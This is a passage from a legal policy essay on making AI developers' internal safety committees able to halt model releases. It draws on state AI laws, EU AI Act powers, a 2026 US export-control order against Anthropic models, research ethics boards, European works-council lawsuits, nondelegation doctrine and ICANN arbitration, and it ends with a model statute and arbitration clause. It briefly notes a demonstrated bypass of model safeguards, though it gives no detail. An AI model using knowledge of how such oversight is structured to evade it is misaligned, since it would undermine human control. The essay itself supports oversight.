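A short amendment could require every large developer to name a safety body that management cannot dismiss, and make it a violation to release or use a model in defiance of that body's halt order. It could also delay any reduction in the body's powers until 30 days after the change is published, and expressly allow the attorney general to seek an injunction. Since every large developer would have to give its safety body the same minimum powers, none could reduce its legal risk by leaving them out. Developers could still appoint members who defer to management, so the amendment would also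 need rules on independence.

### New York, Illinois and SB 813

New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version is closer to SB 53 and omits the ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

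Illinois's law is SB 315. Perez describes state AI statutes in general as requiring reporting, assessment or disclosure rather than granting powers to halt. In New York and Illinois, as in California, the committee in the Friday example would therefore depend mainly on what the developer had promised in its own framework.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI models as safe, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over harm. A developer that defied its safety committee might have lost its certificate and therefore that protection. This could have been a stronger deterrent than a $1 million penalty, but it would not have stopped the release.

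### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the power to halt a model. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is formally a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

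The Commission could use this power even if the developer had no safety committee. A panel of independent scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which the Commission can then evaluate after demanding documents from the developer. A safety committee's halt order could be useful evidence in that process, but the committee could not require the Commission to act.

The procedure is also unlikely to finish over a weekend. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can move faster if the public interest makes the matter urgent. In the Friday example, the Commission would probably have to act after Monday's release, but it could still order the company to withdraw a hosted model from the European market.

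During talks with the Commission, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and Article 93 also lets the Commission make those commitments binding by formal decision. A developer could offer to withhold models from Europe whenever its safety committee ordered a halt. If the Commission made that commitment binding, defying the committee would breach the decision, and the developer could no longer withdraw the commitment by rewriting its framework.

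The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. As Stelling and colleagues note, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model.

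The code sets more requirements for internal oversight than SB 53 does. Signatories must assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, make particular executives responsible for managing the risk, and give these people adequate resources. But signatories do not have to give the oversight body a veto over releases.

OpenAI's framework assigns European oversight to the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides its models in the EU. The framework does not cover disagreements between that board and the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee ordered a halt and the Irish board allowed the European release, the Commission would have to decide whether the release met OpenAI's duties under the Act, not which body had authority.

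### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to stop two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without relying on a safety framework or the company's consent. The order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all users. The two were versions of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 publicly with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It had given Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

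The Commerce Department's ban on access by foreign nationals included those employed by Anthropic. The government cited national-security authorities and a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. It did not publish the order, its precise legal basis or a specific security finding. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government loosened its restrictions in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

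A court challenge might not have restored access sooner. If the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs most American export controls on commercial technology, Anthropic could not have sued under the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from that statute. The company might still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers.

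The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that month, and the company complied under protest. Perez found that this request rested on voluntary agreements. An executive order issued a week before the action against Anthropic provided no legal basis for either halt, and it stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staff member, argued that the government had created a licensing system without telling companies how to get a licence. It accepted that the security concerns were serious, but predicted that officials would keep refusing releases until they had a standard for judging them. It also warned that delays were expensive, because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release.

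The export-control order took effect far faster than a penalty under SB 53 or a decision under Article 93 normally could. But the government decided when to issue and lift it. In the Friday example, the safety committee could warn the Commerce Department about Monday's release, and the department might order a halt within hours. The department could also ignore the warning, or let the company resume the release while the committee still objected.

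## Research ethics boards and works councils

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models within hours, but it answered to nobody inside the company. A legislature can instead give legal force to a refusal by a body inside the institution. American law has done this for decades with institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on people. French law gives a weaker power to works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's employees, and since 2025 French courts have enforced it by ordering employers to suspend AI tools.

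### The review board's veto

A hospital or university that tests drugs on people often has its own review board, made up largely of its own staff. The board resembles an AI developer's safety committee in structure. Two overlapping sets of federal regulations give it power. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules cover trials of drugs, medical devices and other products the agency regulates, whoever pays for them. The Common Rule covers research on people that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other federal departments conduct or support.

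Under section 56.109 of the FDA's *IRB Functions and Operations*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, a board can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it. Approval normally takes a majority of the members present at a meeting, and a board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. Researchers cannot change an approved study without the board's consent, except to remove an immediate danger to participants.

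The board can also stop research that has already begun. Section 56.113 lets it suspend or terminate approval when researchers depart from its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The board must promptly report the decision and its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the FDA.

Under section 56.112, an institution's officials may reject research that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the same powers in sections 46.109, 46.112 and 46.113. Most AI safety committees have no comparable rule. In the Friday example, such a rule would let the chief executive cancel a release that the committee supported, but not go ahead with one that it had stopped.

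### Penalties for going ahead without approval

A review board does not need to sue anyone. Research without its approval breaks federal rules, and federal agencies punish the breach.

*Administrative Actions for Noncompliance*, a later part of the same code, sets out the FDA's main sanctions against boards and institutions. The agency usually starts with an inspection and a letter. Until the institution corrects the problem, the FDA can require the board to withhold approval of new studies, stop recruitment to existing ones, or end existing studies if doing so would not endanger participants.

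If a board or institution keeps breaking the rules and participants' rights or welfare suffer, the FDA can disqualify it. The agency then approves no new trials there and may ignore data from earlier trials when a company applies to sell the product they tested. The FDA can also ask the Justice Department to bring civil or criminal proceedings. Separate rules let the agency disqualify individual investigators.

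HHS enforces the Common Rule through its control of research money. An institution must promise in a written assurance to follow the rule before it can carry out HHS-supported research on people. HHS can restrict that assurance, and under section 46.123 it can suspend or end its funding for a project.

Rejecting trial data or withdrawing federal research grants would not work well as a sanction against an AI developer. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell its product, so losing its trial data can set it back years. An American AI developer needs no such permission to release a model and does not depend on federal research grants. A statute that gave its safety committee a veto would need other penalties.

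### The suspension at a New York institute

In July 2021 the review board at the New York State Psychiatric Institute learned that a participant in a depression trial had died by suicide. The trial was for older adults who were not taking medication for their depression. OHRP's *Determination Letter* (2023), from the HHS office that oversees research on people, reports that researchers had taken the participant off antidepressants to meet this condition, and that the participant had then received a placebo. The board had not approved taking the participant off antidepressants, and the consent form did not mention the risks of doing so.

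The board suspended new enrolment on 11 August, sixteen days after it received the report. By late November it had suspended five of the same investigator's studies. The National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the trial, had separately stopped work on three of them. Its auditors later checked the files of 45 participants and could not confirm the eligibility of 41 of them.

OHRP then found that several other investigators at the institute were also departing from board-approved plans. On 23 June 2023 it restricted the institute's assurance, which required all HHS-supported human research there to stop immediately, except where continuing was in a participant's best interest. The institute had already paused all its human research, regardless of funder, earlier that month. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* reported that 417 studies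 were halted and that federal agencies rarely suspend research across a whole organisation.

HHS lifted the restriction in January 2025, after more than eighteen months. By then the institute had agreed to use outside review boards while it rebuilt its own, and to let outside monitors check each study after the first and third participants joined. When HHS closed the investigation that April, it still expected monthly reports until at least December 2026. The original investigator had left the institute, and The Transmitter's *FDA describes objectionable conditions at New York State Psychiatric Institute* reports that two studies from his trial were retracted.

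Nothing in these letters suggests that anyone defied the board's suspensions, but the researchers had ignored its earlier conditions, and the whole institute lost a year and a half of federally supported research as a result. A penalty that large gives managers a strong reason to make sure their staff obey the board. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a regulator stopping all of the developer's large training runs because several teams had ignored its safety committee. But the federal halt came almost two years after the death, so it worked as a deterrent, not as a way to stop dangerous work quickly.

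### Weak and captive boards

The institute's board had a veto but often failed to use it well. In another of the investigator's studies, the board asked him to add the withdrawal of medication to both the research plan and the consent form. He changed only the plan, but the board approved the form and later reapproved it several times without the missing information.

OHRP observed that most of the board's members were long-serving and generally seemed not to ask how researchers would manage participants whose depression got worse. The institute had trouble recruiting new members, had fewer analysts than before, and had one director doing work previously split between two. The FDA had inspected the board in early 2023, and the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2024) listed further objectionable conditions.

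Federal rules do little to make review boards independent. A board needs at least one member with no other tie to the institution, and members cannot review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The other members can all be colleagues of the researchers. In a survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, Campbell and colleagues found that 36 per cent of board members at academic institutions had some relationship with industry in the previous year.

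An institution can also send its research to an outside commercial board. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented a company and a risky surgical gel and submitted a plan to test it on people. Two boards rejected the plan, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it. An AI developer allowed to choose its own reviewer could similarly seek a lenient one.

The agencies that oversee the boards have few staff. In an interview republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Lisa Buchanan, who had led compliance at the HHS office, estimated that the New York investigation took 60 to 70 per cent of her team's time. A regulator of AI safety committees might oversee only a handful of companies, but it would need staff who understand their models.

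### French works councils and AI tools

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before they introduce new technology or make an important change to working conditions. Management can reject the council's opinion, so the council can delay a decision but not veto it. But French law makes the council a legal person, so it can sue the company in its own name, which an AI developer's safety committee usually cannot do.

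The first ruling on AI came from the court in Nanterre, near Paris, on 14 February 2025. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* explains that the company had told its works council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council asked repeatedly for a consultation and sued in June. The company opened one in September, but the council complained that staff were already using the tools.

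The company replied that it was only running a pilot. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal, saw this as the central issue, because it was unclear whether an employer had to consult before an experiment or only before adopting the tool permanently. The court decided that the pilot was a first stage of deployment and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. It also fined the company, according to Mondaq. An AI developer could make the same argument by describing its own engineers' wide use of a new model as testing.

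CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* notes that in July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered a press group to suspend its generative AI tools until it had consulted its works council. SNJ, a journalists' union, describes what appears to be the same case, against the publisher Infopro Digital. Management had claimed that generative AI was not a new technology. The court ordered the company to switch off the tools or pay €1,000 for each day it failed to comply, and awarded €5,000 in damages to each of the councils involved.

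The Nanterre court ruled again in January 2026, against the software company CS Group. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the company wanted to use two new programs in place of one that recorded employees' skills. It argued that no consultation was necessary because the old program already used AI. The judge accepted that it did, but only two business units had used it, while the new programs would cover all staff and provide information for their annual appraisals.

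The judge ordered CS Group to open a consultation and to suspend the new programs in the meantime. Starting a month after formal delivery of the judgment, the company would owe €500 a day for each order it disobeyed, for up to 90 days. The total could reach at most €90,000, which would mean little to a large AI developer. But the lawsuit had already had some effect, because CS Group paused the rollout while it waited for the ruling.

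The council sued on 21 November and won about ten weeks later. Even this urgent procedure would have been too slow for the Friday example. But it kept the dispute simple, because the judge only had to decide whether the company had clearly broken its duty to consult, not whether the software would harm anyone. The model halt clause would simplify a case over a halt order in much the same way.

French judges have not required employers to consult works councils about every AI tool. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that in February 2026 a Paris court found one employer's introduction of Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant was not a large enough project to require consultation. These rulings also concern councils at companies that use AI, and the councils' task is to protect employees. A council at an AI developer might delay a tool that changed employees' jobs, but would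 struggle to use these rulings to delay a release that endangered the public.

### The refused injunction in Hamburg

German works councils have a stronger power over a shorter list of subjects, on which an employer cannot act without the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, and until then the council can ask a court to stop the employer from acting.

In Hamburg, a works council at a medical technology manufacturer sought a temporary injunction to ban the use of ChatGPT and similar tools at work. It also wanted the company to remove the guidelines allowing their use from its intranet. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) explain that use was voluntary and that employees had to open private accounts at their own expense.

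The Hamburg labour court refused the council's request on 16 January 2024 because none of the subjects on the list applied. The council had a say over rules on employees' general conduct, but Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2024) explains that the court saw these guidelines as rules on how employees did their work. According to Employment Law Worldview, the council's rights over monitoring technology and workplace health did not apply either. The private accounts weakened the monitoring argument because the employer could not see what employees typed into them. Company accounts that recorded their use would have given the council a better case.

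The outcome of the case depended on the list of subjects. If a statute listed only releases as subject to an AI safety committee's veto, the committee would similarly be unable to veto internal use.

### A model statutory veto

An amendment to SB 53 could make it a violation to defy a halt order, but the attorney general would still have to bring the case. A fuller statute could combine the American review board's veto with the French works council's right to sue. Its main terms might be:

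1. Every large AI developer must have a safety committee. Most members must have no other job with the company and no financial interest in it. The company may dismiss a member only for misconduct and with the regulator's consent.
2. A developer may not train a model above a set size, use it extensively inside the company or release it without the committee's written approval.
3. The committee may suspend its approval if it reasonably believes that the model could cause catastrophic harm. It must give written reasons to the company and the regulator on the same day.
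4. Management may stop work that the committee has approved. It may not start or continue work that the committee has refused or suspended.
5. The committee may sue in its own name and at the company's expense. A judge must hear an urgent request within 24 hours and order the company to comply if the committee acted within its powers. The regulator may also sue, and each day of disobedience carries a penalty set as a share of the company's worldwide revenue.
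6. The company may appeal to the regulator, which must confirm, change or lift the committee's decision within ten days. The decision stays in force until then. The regulator may replace a committee that repeatedly neglects its duties.

In the Friday example, the committee could take its written order to a judge on Saturday without needing the support of the company's board, a nonprofit parent or the attorney general. The judge would ask whether the model was large enough for the law to apply and whether the committee had reasonable grounds, and could then forbid Monday's release. Management could not weaken the committee's power by rewriting the company's safety framework.

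The fourth term copies section 56.112 of the FDA's rules. It would let executives stop a model they think too dangerous even if the committee disagreed, which addresses one worry about strong safety committees. The committee's approval also should not protect the company from lawsuits, because management might then treat it as insurance.

Developers could object that committee members would be too cautious, because the public would blame members for a disaster they had allowed, but few people would notice the benefits of a model they had delayed. Critics have long made the same objection to research review boards. It has some merit, which is why the sixth term provides a quick appeal.

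The opposite danger is that the committee approves everything. The first term makes its members more independent than those of most review boards, but the company would still choose them, and members who want to be reappointed may avoid saying no. A legislature could let the regulator appoint some of the members, or limit each member to a single term.

### A board created by Congress

Congress could go further and create the safety body itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence and runs it as a single project. An act of Congress would authorize a civilian board of technical experts to approve or forbid the project's most important steps.

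The board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new level of computing power and whether it could use the model for particular kinds of research. Before each step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Checkpoints would come before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before the model gained access to more systems or data.

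A project team could pass a checkpoint only with a supermajority of the board's votes. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, any two members could block the project. Doubt would therefore lead to a halt, whereas a committee that needs a majority to issue a halt order lets work continue when its members are divided.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants junior staff to be able to halt a training run immediately. They would have to justify the halt to internal safety teams, perhaps within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to resume. She acknowledges that an employee could misuse this power to sabotage the project, but expects that requiring senior approval for longer pauses would reduce the risk. Her proposal would probably handle the Friday example better than any arrangement that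 depends on a court.

She models appointments on two nuclear safety bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three of the defence board's five members can belong to the same political party. She regards the commission as the closest model for the AI board's powers because its decisions bind nuclear plant operators.

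In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the commission, before his term had ended. This reveals a weakness in the model, because a president who wanted an AI project to move faster could also dismiss board members who kept voting to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal lets the president order a halt and the board refuse a restart, but the board's power would mean little if the president could replace its members.

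### The limit on private regulators

Unlike Hastings-Woodhouse's board, which would belong to the government, the committee in the model statute would consist of private citizens with legal power over a company. In the United States, this raises a constitutional question under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving a private body its power to regulate unless a public authority keeps control.

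The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Carter v. Carter Coal* in 1936, when it struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, fix hours and wages for the whole industry, including competitors who disagreed. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a new law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government agency made the final decision.

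Two recent disputes have tested how much control the government must keep. In the first, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most American brokerage firms must join, tried to expel a member, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, had reviewed the case. The judges thought Alpine would probably win on this point, because expulsion would put it out of business before any public official had considered the matter. They let the rest of FINRA's procedure continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the temporary ruling in place.

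The other dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces national rules on doping and track safety. In 2022 an appeals court held that the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the commission power to change them. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law, but in July 2024 the first court held that the authority still had too much freedom to investigate and punish people.

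In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals courts' conflicting decisions on the horseracing authority's powers and told those courts to reconsider, without deciding whether the powers were lawful. It had just upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, partly because the private company that helped run the scheme was subordinate to a government agency.

### Applying the limit to a company's own committee

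The model statute probably passes this test. FINRA and the horseracing authority regulate a whole industry, whereas the safety committee would bind only the company that appointed it. Legislatures often decide which body within a company holds a particular power. Since 2002, for example, federal law has required the audit committees of companies listed on American stock exchanges to appoint and oversee the outside auditors. Review boards at private hospitals have also had a veto over research for decades.

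A developer could reply that the committee would be internal only in name, because its members would be independent, management could not dismiss them freely, and the law would force the company to obey them. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the US Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule under which a landowner needed the neighbours' consent to build a home for poor elderly people. The neighbours could refuse for any reason, and no official could overrule them.

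Legislators can draft the statute to meet much of this objection. In *Cusack v. Chicago* (1917), the court had upheld a city ban on billboards in residential streets, which the neighbours could only lift, by majority consent to a particular billboard. The second term of the model statute works in the same way, because the legislature forbids large training runs and releases until the committee approves them. The third term is more exposed to the objection because it lets the committee suspend work it has already approved, but the committee must have reasonable grounds and the regulator can overrule it.

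The *Alpine* ruling makes the sixth term especially important. A committee that could keep a model off the market indefinitely, with no review by a public official, would be vulnerable to legal challenge. A ten-day halt to a single model is much less serious than expulsion from an industry, although a developer would argue that even a short delay could make it lose its lead permanently.

A state law would face a slightly different test. The part of the doctrine that protects Congress's own powers does not apply to states, but due process does, and *Roberge* concerned a local rule. Some state constitutions also limit the powers that a legislature can give to private bodies. In state or federal court, a separate committee for each developer would be easier to defend than one private committee for the whole industry, particularly if some developers could use the shared committee to block their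 rivals' models.

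## ICANN's move from advisory review to binding arbitration

A developer can submit to an outside decision-maker without waiting for a legislature. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, did so by rewriting its bylaws. ICANN decides which endings, such as .com, internet addresses can have, and people harmed by a board decision can ask a panel of arbitrators to review it. The panels were advisory at first, but since 2016 the bylaws have described the process as binding arbitration. A dispute over .web shows that a board can still keep considerable freedom under such a system.

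### ICM Registry and the advisory panel

ICM Registry wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN's board authorised contract talks in June 2005 but rejected the resulting contract in March 2007, after several governments and parts of the pornography industry objected. ICM then brought the first case under ICANN's Independent Review Process, which checks whether ICANN has followed its articles of incorporation and bylaws.

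Three arbitrators heard the case, and in February 2010 a majority sided with ICM. They found that the board had already decided in 2005 that the application met ICANN's criteria, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with its duty to apply its policies neutrally and fairly.

The panel concluded that its declaration was advisory, so ICANN was still free to ignore it. In the declaration, which ICANN (2016) later filed as an exhibit in another case, the panel acknowledged that the bylaws were ambiguous. Its members were arbitrators working under arbitration rules, and ICANN's officers had told Congress that the process was "independent arbitration". But the bylaws let a panel only "declare" whether the board had broken the rules and "recommend" that it pause a decision. The board then had to "consider" the declaration, if feasible at its next meeting. ICANN had also left out of its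 procedures the usual rule that an award is final and binding.

ICANN's board approved .xxx more than a year later, in March 2011, but it did so by choice. An AI developer's policy that lets a safety committee "recommend" a halt for management to "consider" would probably also be read as advisory, even if the committee's members were eminent and its hearings formal.

### DCA Trust and the fight over .africa

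DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA), a nonprofit registered in Mauritius, applied in 2012 to run .africa. A committee of governments that advises ICANN objected, and ICANN rejected the application in June 2013. DCA asked for an independent review that October. In March 2014, DCA learned that ICANN was about to sign a contract with ZACR, a South African company that was DCA's only competitor for .africa, and asked ICANN to wait. ICANN signed the next day, two days ahead of schedule.

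In May 2014 the review panel told ICANN to stop processing applications for .africa until it had decided the case. That month ICANN and DotConnectAfrica Trust also argued over whether the panel's decisions were binding. DotConnectAfrica Trust (2014) maintained that the process was arbitration under California law, regardless of what ICANN called it. In a later memo, ICANN (2014) quoted someone who had helped draft the process as saying that the board would "retain final decision-making authority".

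The panel agreed with DCA that August, for reasons reproduced in the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015). ICANN had adopted a set of arbitration rules, its own procedures nowhere described the result as advisory, and it had made every applicant give up the right to sue in court. The panel wrote that if ICANN wanted a process "with no teeth", it should at least have told applicants so before they paid for one. According to Domain Incite, a trade news site, the panel considered itself free to depart from the ICM decision because ICANN had since changed the procedure.

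DCA won the case in July 2015. The panel found that ICANN's board should have investigated the governments' objection before accepting it, and it made ICANN pay the costs of the review. But on the main question, it only recommended that ICANN keep .africa on hold and continue processing DCA's application. The bylaws still gave the panel no express power to order more.

ICANN followed the recommendation, but DCA failed the evaluation because it lacked enough support from African governments. ZACR received .africa in 2017. DCA had meanwhile sued ICANN in California, where an appeals court ruled against DCA in 2021. DCA had persuaded the panel that the review must be binding because applicants could not sue, so the court did not let DCA argue that it could sue. A nonprofit or trust that agrees to arbitrate disputes over halt orders should likewise expect to lose the option of an ordinary lawsuit.

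### The 2016 bylaws

In 2016 the US government was preparing to give up its remaining oversight of ICANN, and the groups that take part in ICANN's work wanted a stronger check on its board. The board adopted new bylaws on 27 May. Section 4.3 of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), the main provision on reviews, describes the review process as "a final, binding arbitration process". ICANN "intends, agrees, and consents to be bound" by the review panels' decisions, and a claimant agrees to the same by filing a claim.

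The section also makes the arbitrators more independent. It provides for a standing panel of at least seven people with legal expertise. They serve five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. ICANN and the claimant each choose one panel member to hear a case, and those two choose the third. ICANN pays the administrative costs. The losing side can appeal to the full standing panel within 60 days.

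The board must still vote on how to respond to a decision, and it can vote to reject the decision. But the decision remains final either way, and the claimant can ask a court to enforce it without arguing the facts and the law again. If the winner is the Empowered Community, a body through which ICANN's constituent groups act together, the board must comply within 30 days.

ICANN promised not to argue that the Empowered Community or one of its own advisory committees lacks the legal capacity to bring a claim or enforce a decision. The same promise from a company would be particularly useful to its safety committee. It would remove one obstacle, but a court might still refuse to hear a case in which the company was, in substance, suing itself.

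Two limits survived the reform. A panel can "declare" that ICANN broke its rules, but under the list of its powers it can still only "recommend" that ICANN suspend a decision while the board considers the panel's opinion. When a claim concerns the directors' duties, the panel cannot replace their reasonable business judgment with its own.

### The .web decision

ICANN auctioned the right to run .web in July 2016. Nu Dotco won with a bid of $135 million, and soon afterwards Verisign, which runs .com, disclosed that it had supplied the money in exchange for Nu Dotco's promise to transfer .web to it. The runner-up, Afilias, argued that this secret arrangement broke the auction rules. ICANN did not rule on that claim. In 2018 its staff moved towards signing a contract with Nu Dotco, and that November Afilias asked for a review.

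The panel ruled in May 2021 that ICANN had violated its articles and bylaws. ICANN (2021) called the case the first test of the strengthened process. Afilias had asked the panel to order ICANN to disqualify Nu Dotco and offer Afilias the .web contract, but the panel refused both requests. It held that ICANN had the expertise to decide first whether the arrangement broke the rules, and recommended that ICANN keep .web on hold until its board had decided.

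ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited (Afilias)* (2022) records the board's response. In January 2022 the board acknowledged the violations and agreed to pay Afilias about $929,000 for legal fees and the costs of the review. It called the rest a "non-binding recommendation" and referred it to a committee. ICANN kept .web on hold in the meantime. Murphy (2023) reported in *.web fight back in “court”* that the board decided in April 2023 that Nu Dotco had broken no rules and told staff to proceed with its application.

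Afilias's successor, Altanovo, filed a second review that July. ICANN (2023) responded that the board had done what the panel recommended and that its conclusion was "entitled to deference". No panel decided whether ICANN was right. CircleID's *The Long Wait for .web Ends* (2026) reports that the parties resolved their disputes on confidential terms and that Verisign now controls .web.

ICANN complied with the panel's decision by paying the amount ordered and considering the issues the panel had asked it to consider. Afilias won the case but still lost the domain, because the binding part of the decision concerned only ICANN's past conduct. If a similar panel heard the Friday example, it could declare that the company had broken its rules and recommend that the board reconsider. The board could reconsider, still approve the release, and claim deference for its judgment.

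### What makes a decision an enforceable award

A company cannot turn a decision into an arbitral award just by calling it one. American, English and German courts differ on the details, but an enforceable award generally requires an agreement to arbitrate, a real dispute, an independent tribunal and a final decision.

Binding arbitration requires an agreement between separate parties. The Federal Arbitration Act, the main American statute on the subject, enforces written promises to arbitrate that form part of a contract involving commerce. A halt order usually rests on a board resolution or a company policy, neither of which is a contract. ICANN put its agreement to arbitrate in its bylaws, which claimants accept when they file. A Delaware company would do better to sign a separate contract, because Section 115 of Delaware's corporation law does not allow a charter or bylaws to keep claims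 about the company's internal affairs, such as a breach of duty by its directors, out of the state's courts.

The tribunal also needs a dispute to decide. In *Arenson v Casson Beckman Rutley* (1975), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether an accountant who valued shares was acting as an arbitrator. Lord Wheatley looked for a dispute that the parties had already formulated and submitted to someone for a judicial decision. A committee that halts a model has no such dispute before it. It has judged risk from test results, and the dispute begins when the chief executive refuses to obey.

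Finality is easier to arrange. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrators failed to make a "mutual, final, and definite" decision on the matter submitted to them. A halt order often lasts only until the company has run more tests, and the full board can usually overrule it. A contract could remove the board's power to overrule and could make each order final for a fixed period, such as 30 days.

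A carefully drafted contract could therefore fix the problems of agreement and finality. Independence is harder, because the committee is part of the company.

### Why a company's own committee is probably not independent

German courts have often dealt with this question because German clubs and associations commonly have their own tribunals. In 2004 the Federal Court of Justice held that a body set up by an association's statutes, whatever the statutes call it, is a true arbitral tribunal only if it is independent and impartial and both sides have an equal say in its composition. Otherwise, its decision is an internal act of the association, which a member can challenge in the ordinary courts.

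In 2016, the same court treated the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a true tribunal in a case brought by the speed skater Claudia Pechstein. It accepted that sports federations strongly influenced the list of possible arbitrators, but found that the tribunal did not belong to any one federation. Germany's Constitutional Court set that judgment aside in 2022 because Pechstein had been denied a public hearing, which is a separate issue from whether the body was a true tribunal.

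English courts are somewhat more flexible. In *England and Wales Cricket Board v Kaneria* (2013), the High Court treated an appeal panel under the board's disciplinary rules as an arbitral tribunal, which allowed the board to summon a reluctant witness. The case helps internal bodies, but the panel was hearing a player's appeal against a ban under a procedure much like a court's. A safety committee that had issued the disputed order would be in a far weaker position.

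New York courts have ruled both ways on contracts that let one party's board or employee decide disputes between the parties. In *Cross & Brown v. Nelson* (1957), an appeals court refused to enforce an employment contract that made the employer's board of directors the arbitrator of disputes with the employee, relying on the old rule that nobody may judge their own case. But in *Westinghouse v. New York City Transit Authority* (1993), the state's highest court upheld a contract that let an employee of the authority decide disputes with a supplier. The supplier was a large company that had knowingly accepted the term, and it could still ask a court to review the decision.

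The German test would exclude most AI safety committees because the company appoints their members, pays them and can often dismiss them. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, so if the nonprofit brought a claim against the PBC, the PBC could object that its opponent's committee was judging the case. The PBC might lose that argument in New York, given *Westinghouse*, but a safety arrangement should not depend on that outcome.

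### The committee orders and an outside tribunal enforces

A company can avoid the problem by having outside arbitrators, rather than the committee, act as the tribunal. The committee issues the halt order, and a contract with a separate entity, such as a parent nonprofit or an independent trust, obliges the company to obey it. If the company disobeys, the entity takes its claim to the arbitrators, who decide whether the company broke the contract and, if so, order it to comply.

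This arrangement satisfies all four conditions. The contract supplies the agreement, and the company's refusal creates the dispute. The arbitrators are independent, and the contract makes their decision final. The committee can remain an internal body because its order only triggers the duty to stop. Construction contracts have long worked similarly. An architect paid by the owner may certify that a builder has finished a stage of the work, and the certificate determines when the owner must pay, although the architect is not an arbitrator.

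The model halt clause discussed earlier sent disputes to the Delaware Court of Chancery. A version for arbitration could replace that part with the following terms:

1. Three arbitrators decide any dispute about a halt notice, including whether the notice falls within this agreement. None of them may have worked for either party or have a financial interest in it.
2. The arbitrators must accept the committee's judgment about the danger unless no reasonable committee could have reached it.
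3. They may order the company to stop, restrict or withdraw the model, and to make the companies it controls do the same.
4. Their decision is final, and any court with jurisdiction may enter judgment on it.

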